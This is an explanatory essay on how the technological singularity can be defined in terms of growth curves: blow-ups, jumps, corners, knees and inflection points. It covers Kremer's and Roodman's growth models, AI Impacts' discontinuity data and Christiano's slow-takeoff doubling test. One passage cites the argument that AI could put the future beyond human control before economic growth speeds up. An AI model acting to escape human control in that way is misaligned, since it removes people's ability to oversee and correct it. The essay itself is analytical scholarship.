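# Defining the technological singularity mathematically: blow-ups, knees and breaks in growth curves

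## What could a singularity in a growth curve be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology advances so fast, usually because of machines more intelligent than people, that human life changes beyond recognition. Writers often explain it as a point on a graph of something like world output or computing power over time, but they disagree about which point. Some mean the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Others mean the point where growth suddenly speeds up, or only where the line starts to look steep. These are different mathematical properties, and a curve can have one without the others.

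Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Several have nothing to do with a curve, such as the arrival of superhuman intelligence or a shift to a new form of social organisation. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible. He also complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume that an infinity must be involved and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

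### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician. It recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. This is Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation, although people often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It gives no quantity or date. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. A function that goes to infinity, as 1/x does near zero, has a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole. Nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that either man had this distinction in mind.

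Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word popular. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected superhuman intelligence to bring it about between 2005 and 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained why he had picked the term. In standard mathematical usage, a singularity is a place where some regular property of a function breaks down, and nothing has to become infinite there. For example, the absolute value of t is zero at t = 0, but it has a sharp corner there and so no single slope. A corner or a sudden step in a growth curve can therefore be called a singularity just as properly as an infinity can.

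The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* reached a much larger public, used the singularity as a metaphor for the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see. Densities there are large but finite. He explained this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), after the writer Kevin Kelly called the mathematical singularity "illusionary" in The Technium, his online book in progress. Kurzweil did not mean a corner or an infinity in the growth curve. He granted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

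Kurzweil's horizon and Vinge's discarded models both express the idea that nobody can predict the future past a certain point. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what forecasters can know, and no feature of a growth curve corresponds to it. Sandberg describes a market model, due to Hamacher, in which prices can become chaotic. Such prices may fluctuate between fixed limits for ever, with no growth, and still be unpredictable, because small errors in the estimate of today's price compound with each step. Conversely, the curve y = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at date T, but anyone who has the formula can calculate every value before then.

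### Reading a growth curve

An imaginary economy starts by producing 100 units a year. Its output doubles every ten years for the first three decades and every five years after that.

| Year | Level y | Increase over the decade | ln y | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 4.61 | – | – |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 5.30 | 6.9% | 10 years |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 5.99 | 6.9% | 10 years |
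| 30 | 800 | 400 | 6.68 | 6.9% | 10 years |
| 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 8.07 | 13.9% | 5 years |
| 50 | 12,800 | 9,600 | 9.46 | 13.9% | 5 years |

The level, y, is the size of whatever is growing. The growth rate is its proportional change per year, which equals the yearly rise in its natural logarithm, ln y. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so every doubling adds the same 0.69 to ln y, whether the economy goes from 100 to 200 or from 400 to 800. If ln y rises by 0.69 over ten years, the growth rate is 0.069 a year, or 6.9%. This figure assumes that growth compounds continuously; a bank that adds interest once a year would have to pay 7.2% to double a deposit in the same time. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

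Growth at a constant rate is exponential. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The bank adds the same fraction of the balance each year, so the amount it adds grows. Exponential growth can be very slow, and this account takes about 70 years to double. If the growth rate rises over time, growth is superexponential, and the curve may or may not reach infinity at a finite date.

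A logarithmic plot shows ln y in place of y, so equal distances up the page represent equal multiples. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The economy in the table gives a straight line for thirty years, then a corner, then another straight line twice as steep. On an ordinary plot that runs up to 12,800, the corner is one-sixteenth of the way up and easy to miss. The tall climb at the right-hand edge is more noticeable, even though the growth rate is constant there.

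The first derivative of a quantity is how fast it changes, and the second derivative is how fast the first derivative changes. For a car's position, these are speed and acceleration. The first derivative of the level is the number of units the economy adds per year, and a positive second derivative means that this yearly addition is growing. The first derivative of ln y is the growth rate, and a positive second derivative means that the growth rate is rising.

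In its first thirty years, the imaginary economy adds 100 units, then 200, then 400, while its growth rate stays constant. The amount added accelerates, but the growth rate doesn't. "Accelerating change" can mean either, which causes a good deal of confusion. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, looked at world output from 1950 to 2003 and found little support for the idea that growth had been accelerating. He meant the growth rate. Any economy that grows at a steady rate is accelerating if growth is measured in dollars added per year.

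### Six candidate definitions

In the formulas below, t is time and T is the date of the supposed singularity.

| Definition | Formula | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up | For example y = C/(T − t) | The curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at T and never crosses it. |
| Jump in the level | ln y = a + gt before T, and a + b + gt after it, with b > 0 | A cliff. On a logarithmic plot, two parallel lines, the later one higher. |
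| Jump in the growth rate | Growth rate g₁ before T, and a larger g₂ after it | No gap in the curve. On a logarithmic plot, two straight lines meet at a corner. |
| Start of a rise in the growth rate | Growth rate g before T, and g + c(t − T) after it, with c > 0 | On a logarithmic plot, a straight line that begins to bend upward, with no corner. |
| Knee | No agreed formula; for instance, the date when the line as drawn reaches 45 degrees | A long flat stretch that appears to turn into a steep one. |
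| Inflection point of an S-shaped curve | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − T))) | A slow start, a steep middle and a flat top at height K. T is the steepest point, halfway up. |

A blow-up is the strictest meaning of "singularity", and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their own successors, uses the word only for this case. People who work with such equations do not generally expect anything real to become infinite. They expect the equation to become inaccurate some time before T, and the interesting question is how far up the curve it stays accurate. Sandberg compares these equations to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but which physicists can still use away from them.

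In mathematics, a discontinuity in a growth curve is a jump in its level, but writers on the singularity use the word loosely. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", which doesn't specify a measured quantity. Output in a real economy can't easily jump, because factories take time to build and workers take time to train. The closest equivalent is the effect of an invention that makes a one-time, permanent cut in the cost of some task. Output rises to a higher path over a few years, then continues to grow at its old rate.

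Hanson himself defines a singularity as a sudden, drastic increase in the growth rate. He estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the last seven millennia and now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast. He therefore counts industrialisation as a singularity, and the start of farming as an earlier one. Because singularities in this sense have happened at least twice, historical data are directly relevant to studying them.

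The growth rate can start to rise without putting a corner or an infinity in the curve. Forethought sketches such a path for AI. As machines take over more of the research, the growth rate of AI capability climbs from the pace of human researchers to a much faster one and then settles there, so that growth is exponential again. The curve can stay finite even if the growth rate never stops climbing. If some capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on for ever, it would soon be enormous, but it would have a finite value on every date.

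The knee is probably the definition most people have in mind when they look at a graph. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, defines it as "the stage at which the pattern begins to appear explosive". This definition depends on how the curve looks, and on an exponential curve the knee moves whenever the graph's vertical scale changes.

Defining the singularity as an inflection point nearly reverses the usual meaning, since an inflection point marks the start of a slowdown. In the standard equation Sandberg gives for a quantity with a ceiling K, the amount added per year is proportional to both the level already reached and the room left under the ceiling, so it peaks when the level reaches half of K. The proportional growth rate falls from the beginning and shows no special change at the inflection point, where it is half its starting value. A singularity of this kind can also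 pass unnoticed. Sandberg reports that D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to progress in physics and found a midpoint in 1925.

### What a useful definition has to do

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis complains that writers on the singularity neglect precise definitions. Precision isn't enough, however, because a precise definition can still depend on an arbitrary choice of units. For example, "the date when world output passes 100 trillion dollars" is precise, but the date changes if the threshold is 100 trillion euros instead.

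A definition should give the same date whatever the units. If an economist counts output in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, every value of ln y drops by 6.9, but the slopes on the logarithmic plot do not change. Of the six definitions, only the knee fails this test.

Changing the measure itself is a harder test of whether a feature belongs to the growth or to the way it is plotted. Forethought points out that chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a chess program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially by the more basic measure. The inflection point of an S-shaped curve disappears when you plot the curve's logarithm, which flattens from start to finish. A corner stays on the same date under any smooth rescaling that always turns a larger value into a larger one and never goes flat, though the ratio between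 the growth rates on either side can change. A blow-up survives when both measures are open-ended, as when you take the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit. It can disappear when the new measure has an upper limit. Forethought describes a machine whose average time between failures rises to infinity at T, but if you measure the share of answers it gets right, the same machine only reaches 100% on that date.

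A definition also has to be detectable in data, which come as separate points. A perfectly smooth curve, with no jump in the growth rate, could pass through all six rows of the table above. "Sudden" therefore has to be defined relative to some timescale, and Hanson uses the doubling time of the preceding period. The switch to farming took a few millennia, which is quick for an economy that had been doubling every quarter of a million years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. Someone who lived through either might not have found it sudden. A blow-up is even harder to detect, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. Forethought concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless the analyst assumes a particular form of equation.

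Finally, something important should happen at the date of a singularity, and the shape of a curve can't tell us whether it does. A change in statistical method can make a series jump even though nothing has changed in what it measures. Kurzweil gives an example of the opposite, an important change that left no mark on the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. When the network later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but the consequences were far larger.

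What counts as a singularity depends mostly on which quantity someone plots. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues for the growth rate of the whole world economy, because nobody uses the word "singularity" for an improvement too local to affect the total. That makes gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, the natural series to test. Nobody recorded GWP for most of history, so population often has to stand in for it. This is reasonable for periods when most people lived near subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people.

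## Does a growth curve have a knee?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the "knee of the curve" as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He thought the capacity of information technology and the rate at which engineers switch to new technical approaches were both beginning to reach it, and that explosive change would soon follow. He marked the knee on a graph with time running from 0 to 10 and technological capability from 0 to 160.

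In the blog post *singularity is near*, amitp (2005) objected that "Exponential curves do not have knees." If you redraw the curve at another scale, the knee appears somewhere else, always near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent. The post quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that if you replot the curve five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* includes drawings by Philip Winston that show the same effect. His curve of progress looks vertical thirty years from now, but when he extends it by another ten years, the part that looked vertical looks flat.

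In a CITP post on the singularity, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that exponential growth is common and does not make a quantity special. Kevin Kenny, one of his readers, added that an exponential "looks the same wherever you're standing".

### Why the knee moves

Kenny's remark follows from the formula for exponential growth, y = A e^(rt), where A is the level in year 0 and r is the growth rate. The level d years after t is A e^(r(t + d)), which equals e^(rd) times the level at t. Moving d years along the curve therefore has the same effect as multiplying every value by a constant. At 3% growth, the curve for 1900 to 2000 is the curve for 1800 to 1900 with every number on the vertical axis multiplied by about 20.

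No rule can pick a special date from the shape of an exponential curve and give the same date in any units. If the curve grows at rate r, multiplying every value by e^(rd) only changes the units, so the rule would have to give the same date as before. But the multiplied curve is also the original curve moved d years earlier, so the rule would also have to give a date d years earlier.

Keith Duggar, a reader of amitp, pointed out that the blog post was wrong to call exponentials "scale-free", because an exponential has its own timescale. Growth at 3% a year has a doubling time of 23 years whether you count in dollars or euros. But no date or level on an exponential curve is special.

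The usual mathematical measure of how sharply a line bends is its curvature, y″/(1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the second derivative. An exponential is almost straight at both ends, since it is nearly flat early on and nearly vertical later, so its curvature has a peak in between. For this curve y″ = ry′, and the curvature is therefore ry′/(1 + y′²)^(3/2). Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives 1 + y′² = 3y′², so the peak is where the slope is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Since the slope is also r times the level, the date of the peak is

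t = (1/r) ln(1/(√2 rA)).

Curvature peaks when the level reaches 1/(√2 r), which at 3% growth is 23.6 in whatever unit you use. Suppose an economy produces a billion dollars in year 0 and grows at 3%. If you count in billions, the knee comes in year 105, when output is 23.6 billion. If you count in millions, it comes 125 years before year 0, when output was 23.6 million. The gap is ln(1,000)/0.03, or about 230 years. Measuring time in decades instead of years, with output still in billions, moves the knee from year 105 to year 29. Defining the knee as the point where the slope reaches 45 degrees doesn't remove the dependence on units. With time in years, that point comes 12 years after the peak in curvature, and switching from billions to millions moves it by the same 230 years.

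Where a reader sees a knee in an exponential curve depends on the plot's vertical scale. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) plotted one exponential four times, expanding the vertical scale each time, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

A hyperbola's knee also moves when the units change. For y = C/(T − t), the curvature is greatest √C years before T, where the slope is exactly 1. If y is in millions and C is 10,000, the knee comes 100 years before T, when y is 100 million. In billions, the same curve has C = 10, and the knee comes about 3.2 years before T. The blow-up stays at T in both cases, because a quantity that grows past every limit in millions also does so in billions.

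### What knee-finding software computes

Another reader of amitp mentioned Kneedle, an algorithm for finding the point where adding more of something to a computer system stops being worthwhile. Kneedle smooths the data and rescales both axes so the curve fits a unit square. It then finds the point where the curve is furthest from the diagonal between its two ends, and a sensitivity setting controls how clear the gap must be to count as a knee. On a curve that bends upward, the slope at this point equals the average slope over the whole plot.

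Kneedle rescales the axes, so it finds the same knee whether the data are in millions or billions, but the knee's position depends on where the data start and stop. For 3% growth over 100 years, the point furthest from the diagonal is in year 62. Adding another century of the same growth moves it to year 140. Any other 100-year stretch of the curve also has its knee 62 years after the start, which is what Jurvetson complained about. When an engineer tests a server from no load to full load, the ends of the plot are the limits of the server's load, whereas a historical series often starts in the first year with records and ends in the year someone drew the graph.

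### A knee as a threshold

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil argued that even a smooth exponential becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". This makes the knee a threshold, which can have a definite date if something outside the curve sets its level.

In Kurzweil's own parable about water lilies, the lily pads on a lake double in number every few days, and they go from covering less than 1% of the water to covering all of it in seven doublings. The day they pass 1% is the same whether you count pads or square metres, because the lake has a fixed size. If the lake had no edge, that day would be like any other. To date a knee in technology this way, we would need to know what level of technology transforms society, and we can't get that from the growth curve.

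Modis believes that every real exponential is the early part of an S-shaped curve, so he tried to estimate the curve's ceiling from its knee. He put the knee of world population at 1950, when the population was 28% of his forecast ceiling of 9 billion. For American oil production he got 10%, and for the number of transistors on a chip about 3%. He concluded that the ceiling is less than 100 times higher than the knee, which would rule out most of the growth Kurzweil predicted. But Modis chose these knees by judgement, so his estimate has the same weakness that he found in Kurzweil's knee. He acknowledged that some historians date the population explosion to the middle of the 17th century, which would put the knee three centuries earlier and at 8% of the ceiling.

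### Jumps, corners and gradual rises

These objections apply to smooth exponentials, but they don't show that every growth curve is one. A reader of Kelly's republished essay argued that real reorganisations of society happen at particular times, however you scale the axes. Kelly agreed that the older idea of a singularity was about this kind of transition, not exponentials. He admitted that he, like others, had conflated that idea with an intelligence explosion, which is one way such a transition might happen.

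Changing the units of y does not change the slopes on a plot of ln y, so the dates of three kinds of change do not depend on the units. These kinds can be distinguished by their derivatives.

| What happens at date T | ln y | Growth rate (first derivative) | Change in the growth rate (second derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level jumps | Leaps to a higher line | A spike, then back to normal | A spike up and at once a spike down |
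| The growth rate jumps | Has a corner | Steps up and stays up | A single spike |
| The growth rate starts to rise | Begins to bend, with no corner | Begins to climb | Steps up from zero |

A spike here is infinitely tall and narrow, but its area is finite and equals the size of the step. In yearly data, the spike has a finite height. If growth is 1% a year up to some date and 3% afterwards, the yearly change in the growth rate is zero, then two percentage points, then zero again. Each extra derivative magnifies the errors in the data, so the start of a rise is the hardest of the three to find, even with a statistical test for breaks.

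Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the same distinctions in a passage quoted in *Modelling Continuous Progress*. He expected AI to raise the growth rate without a jump in output or even in the growth rate. The essay also explains why people who agree about the history can disagree about whether to call it continuous. World output over 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbola, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden.

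A gradual change can also have a precise date. Suppose one part of an economy grows at 2% a year and another part, which starts out tiny, grows at 10%. The growth rate of the total climbs smoothly from 2% towards 10%, and climbs fastest when the two parts are the same size. The date when this happens doesn't depend on the currency or on where the plot ends. This is perhaps the nearest thing to a real knee, but it requires the sum of two exponentials.

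### Changing the measure

Switching from one measure of chess skill to another can change the shape of a growth curve, whereas switching from dollars to euros only multiplies every value by the same number. Princeton CITP published a graph on which the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, while the computing power they used grew exponentially. Some readers replied, as Forethought later did, that a straight line in Elo should count as exponential improvement.

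In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that either view is mathematically possible. Exponentiating a measure that rises linearly makes it rise exponentially, and taking logarithms reverses this. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are all 200 points apart. Another reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we only know which player is better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably right for chess, but not for tasks such as image recognition, where the error rate is a natural measure. Economic output is an even better case because it adds up, so two identical economies produce twice as much as one.

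Suppose we replace the measure y with z = f(y), where f is smooth and its slope is always positive. The slope of z is then f′(y) times the slope of y. At a corner, y has the same value just before and just after, so f′(y) does too, and the slopes of y and z change by the same factor. The corner therefore has the same date in both measures. If the growth rate of y triples there, so does the growth rate of z, although the ratio between average growth rates over the long periods on either side can still differ between the two measures. A jump in the level also has the same date in both, but its size changes.

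The date T when a growth rate starts to rise is less robust to a change of measure. Squaring y doubles every growth rate, so constant growth stays constant and the rise still begins at T. But replacing y with its logarithm turns constant growth into slowing growth, and the growth rate of the new measure may keep falling for years after T. Its trend would still change at T, but growth would not begin to speed up then.

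A bounded scale can hide a blow-up. Suppose y = 10/(T − t), and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 with z = y/(1 + y). Ten years before T, y is 1 and z is 0.5. One year before T, y is 10 and z is 0.91. At T, y is infinite, but z is 1 and rising by only 0.1 a year, so a graph of z shows no sign of the blow-up.

Stretching a bounded scale can create a blow-up in the same way. If a machine gets 10% of answers wrong and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year, it will be perfect in ten years. The number of answers it gives per mistake rises from 10 to 100 after nine years, and to infinity after ten. Chess ratings may have a ceiling, because even infinite computing power could not take a program past perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect play would be rated about 3600, compared with about 3400 to 3500 for the best programs in 2018.

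### Years ahead of the trend

A jump also has to be large relative to some standard, and *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, substantially revised in 2020), uses years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the old trend. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the discontinuity is ln(new level/old level) divided by the old growth rate, minus the years that actually passed. Both calculations give a result in years, whatever units the technology is measured in.

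AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years' progress or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in all but judged only 20 to be "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Grace (2020) summarised the main result as ten historical events that each clearly brought more than a century's progress at once.

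| Event | What AI Impacts measured | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Height of the tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| A new superconductor (YBa₂Cu₃O₇), 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
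| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 |

These figures don't measure how often technology jumps in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes asking the public for likely cases, offering a bounty for them and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and it treats the results as a loose upper bound. A very large number may also reflect a very slow earlier trend. The Eiffel Tower scores 10,000 years because the record for height had hardly moved since the pyramids, but it scores only 54 years if you count just the structures still standing at each date.

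The result also depends on what shape the researchers assume for the earlier trend. They generally choose a straight line or an exponential, and favour an exponential when in doubt. On this basis, the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time. AI Impacts found that if ship sizes had been following a hyperbola, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and a series of smaller jumps in the size of Royal Navy ships disappears. Anyone who applies this measure to world output will also have to choose a shape for the earlier trend.

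It also detects corners poorly. If the growth rate doubles from 2% to 4% and you have data for every year, each new point shows two years' progress at the old rate, so it is only one year ahead. If you have data only every twenty years, the first point after the corner is twenty years ahead and counts as a discontinuity. The survey did find some lasting changes in the rate of progress, which AI Impacts reported separately. For example, after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

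### Four years, then one

Christiano proposed a test for a "slow takeoff", in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence without a sudden leap. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The same should hold for eight years and two years, and so on. The test doesn't require fitting a trend, and units don't matter because it compares output only with its own earlier values.

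An economy that jumped from 3% annual growth to doubling every year would fail the test, because it would have grown by only about 13% in the four years before the jump. The hyperbola y = C/(T − t) passes, even though it goes to infinity at time T. It doubles each time the remaining time to T halves, so it doubles between eight and four years before T, and its first one-year doubling starts only two years before T. A steeper hyperbola fails only if its percentage growth rate rises faster than the square of y.

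AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of gross world product since prehistory and found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and probably had not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. The 300 years after 1300 were almost a third exception, because output doubled then but had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. They don't count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200, before it fell.

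Hanson counts industrialisation as a singularity because growth became so much faster, but it is not on the list because it was gradual by Christiano's test. Each doubling came after another that took no more than four times as long. The two early exceptions rest on estimates a thousand years apart, which are too sparse to show whether output doubled steadily over a millennium or within a single century of it. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong.

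Some also dispute whether output is the right thing to measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could put the future beyond human control before economic growth speeds up at all, in which case the test would produce a result too late.

Output can also fail the test when AI itself has improved steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy with an AI part and everything else, in which AI is too small to affect the total until shortly before it takes over. A commenter on the essay worked out what happens if AI can do the same work as people and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI produces about as much as people do. AI's output has grown from almost nothing to half the total in the previous four years, so if human output has also grown at 3% a year, total output has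 more than doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. But if AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has then risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, although each part of the economy has grown at a constant rate throughout.

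## Which equations reach infinity in finite time?

A curve can reach infinity at a finite date if its growth rate rises fast enough as its level rises. The simplest equation with this property makes the growth rate proportional to a power of the level:

growth rate = s y^B, or dy/dt = s y^(1+B).

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses this equation as the starting point for a model of world output since prehistory. The constant s sets the overall pace, and the scale exponent B determines how the growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises.

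### The blow-up date

The equation is easiest to solve for x = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows and reaches zero when y becomes infinite. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −B y^(−B−1) × s y^(1+B) = −sB.

The powers of y cancel, so x falls in a straight line, by sB a year. It starts at y₀^(−B), where y₀ is today's level, and it reaches zero after y₀^(−B)/(sB) years. Today's growth rate g is s y₀^B, so the time until the blow-up is

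T = 1/(B g).

Converting x back to y gives y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B), where t is measured in years from now. For B = 1, this is the hyperbola C/(T − t).

The formula for T contains neither s nor units of output, so you can calculate T from just today's growth rate and B. The curves in this table all start with 3% growth.

| B | Years until blow-up | First doubling | Length of each later doubling | Rise in level that doubles the growth rate |
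|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 16.7 years | 50% of the one before | 2 times |
| 0.55 | 61 | 19.2 years | 68% of the one before | 3.5 times |
| 0.1 | 333 | 22.3 years | 93% of the one before | 1,024 times |
| 0 | Never | 23.1 years | The same | The growth rate never changes |

The middle value, 0.55, is Roodman's estimate for world output.

The date is finite because the doubling times add up to a finite total. When B = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so their sum never passes 33.3 years. After ten doublings, y is 1,024 times its starting value and will reach infinity in 12 days. The date is still finite for any B above zero, but when B is small, growth speeds up slowly at first. With B = 0.1, the growth rate rises only from 3% to 4.3% in the first century.

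### Deriving B from an economy

B can be derived from a model instead of being picked to fit a curve. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee published a model in which technology limits the size of the population and a larger population speeds up technological progress. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a similar three-part model that leads directly to a value of B.

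Output is A P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is 2/3, 1% more people produce only about 0.67% more output, so income per person falls.

Population in Kremer's model is Malthusian, growing when income per person is above a certain level and shrinking when it is below. Kremer assumes at first that population adjusts instantly, so income per person stays at that level. Better technology (A) then raises only population (P), which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

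Finally, people produce ideas. Inventing something costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer therefore sets the growth rate of technology to qP, where q is research productivity per person.

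Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is qP/(1 − α). This is proportional to P, so B = 1 and population blows up.

Lee linked population to invention for a different reason, following the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objected that this is hard to reconcile with history, because incomes and the pace of invention rose together, and richer people should have felt less pressure to invent. Neither version implies that a populous country must grow faster than a small one. Kremer noted that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use technology invented elsewhere.

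### If ideas get harder to find

Making technology grow at rate qP assumes that a given number of people always improve it by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, which Kremer also adopted:

dA/dt = q P A^φ.

Setting φ = 1 gives the original model. When φ = 0, each person adds the same absolute amount to technology regardless of how much already exists, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology grows. When φ is negative, even the absolute amount each person adds shrinks as technology grows.

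The growth rate of technology is now q P/A^(1−φ). Each time technology improves by 1%, keeping up the pace takes (1 − φ)% more people. But with α = 2/3, that same 1% supports 3% more people. Growth accelerates if 1 − φ is less than 3, which means that φ must be above −2. Replacing A with P^(1−α), to which it is proportional, gives the exponent for any α:

B = 1 − (1 − φ)(1 − α).

When α = 2/3, B is about 0.83 for φ = 0.5 and 0.67 for φ = 0. Research can therefore become much harder without preventing a blow-up.

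Modern research seems to have become harder still. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2017) compared the growth of American productivity with the number of researchers. From 1930 to 2015, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, while research productivity fell by about 5% a year. The ratio of the second rate to the first, β, is 3.4 in this working paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. Since φ = 1 − β, the published figure gives φ = −2.1 and B of about −0.03, so there is no blow-up.

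B is only just too low for population to reach infinity in finite time, however. With B at −0.03, population would have to grow about a billionfold before its growth rate halved, so the curve is practically exponential. Lowering land's share of output, 1 − α, from one-third to 30% makes B positive again, at 0.07. The calculation also combines a measurement of modern research with an economy in which people live at subsistence, and no economy has had both modern research and subsistence living.

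Other combinations of assumptions can produce the same B. Doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas if they duplicate each other's work, but may produce more if they learn from each other. Kremer allows for both by replacing P in the research equation with P^ψ, which makes the exponent ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α). He found that φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2 fit both a B of 1 in the past and steady modern growth of 2% in productivity and 1% in population, a far more optimistic view of research than that of Bloom and colleagues.

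If φ is 4, the population growth rate can be proportional to population even in a model where population has no effect on invention. Kremer rejected this model because technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so with φ = 4 the growth rate of technology should have risen eightfold.

### When every input can grow

Kremer's simplest model leaves out tools and buildings. An economy can make more of these as its output grows, so they don't limit growth as land does. When Kremer adds them and gives land a 10% share of output, the exponent B becomes 1 − 0.1(1 − φ). With the same φ of −2.1, B is now 0.69 instead of −0.03.

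In Roodman's model, technology, capital, population and skills all accumulate. Society invests part of its output in each, and each loses something every year as machines wear out and people die. Steady growth is then very hard to get. Suppose that natural resources are no constraint, so doubling capital, people and skills together doubles output. If all three grow at 3% a year and technology at 1%, output grows at 4%. Investment is a share of output, so it also grows at 4%, faster than the stocks it adds to. The stocks then grow faster, and so does output. Whatever the value of φ, growth stays constant only if technology stands still.

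There is one exception if natural resources are fixed and have a 10% share. Technology growth of 1% can then accompany 10% growth in output and in the other three inputs, because 1% plus nine-tenths of 10% is 10%. Technology keeps growing at 1% only if each 1% of progress requires exactly 10% more research spending, which means φ is −9. At any higher value, growth accelerates. Roodman reworked the figures of Bloom and colleagues to fit this model, in which research uses output instead of researchers' time, and got a φ of −3, which is far too high to prevent a blow-up.

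| What can grow | Blow-up requires | Is φ = −2.1 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology only, with a fixed population | φ above 1 | No |
| Technology and population, with land's share one-third | φ above −2 | No, but only just |
| Technology, capital, population and skills, with a fixed resource share of 10% | φ above −9 | Yes |
| Every input, with nothing fixed | Any φ | Yes |

Textbooks treat steady growth as normal because the standard model, by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, assumes that technology and labour grow at constant rates set outside the model. Capital growth then adjusts to those rates. In Roodman's view, the model assumes steady growth instead of explaining it.

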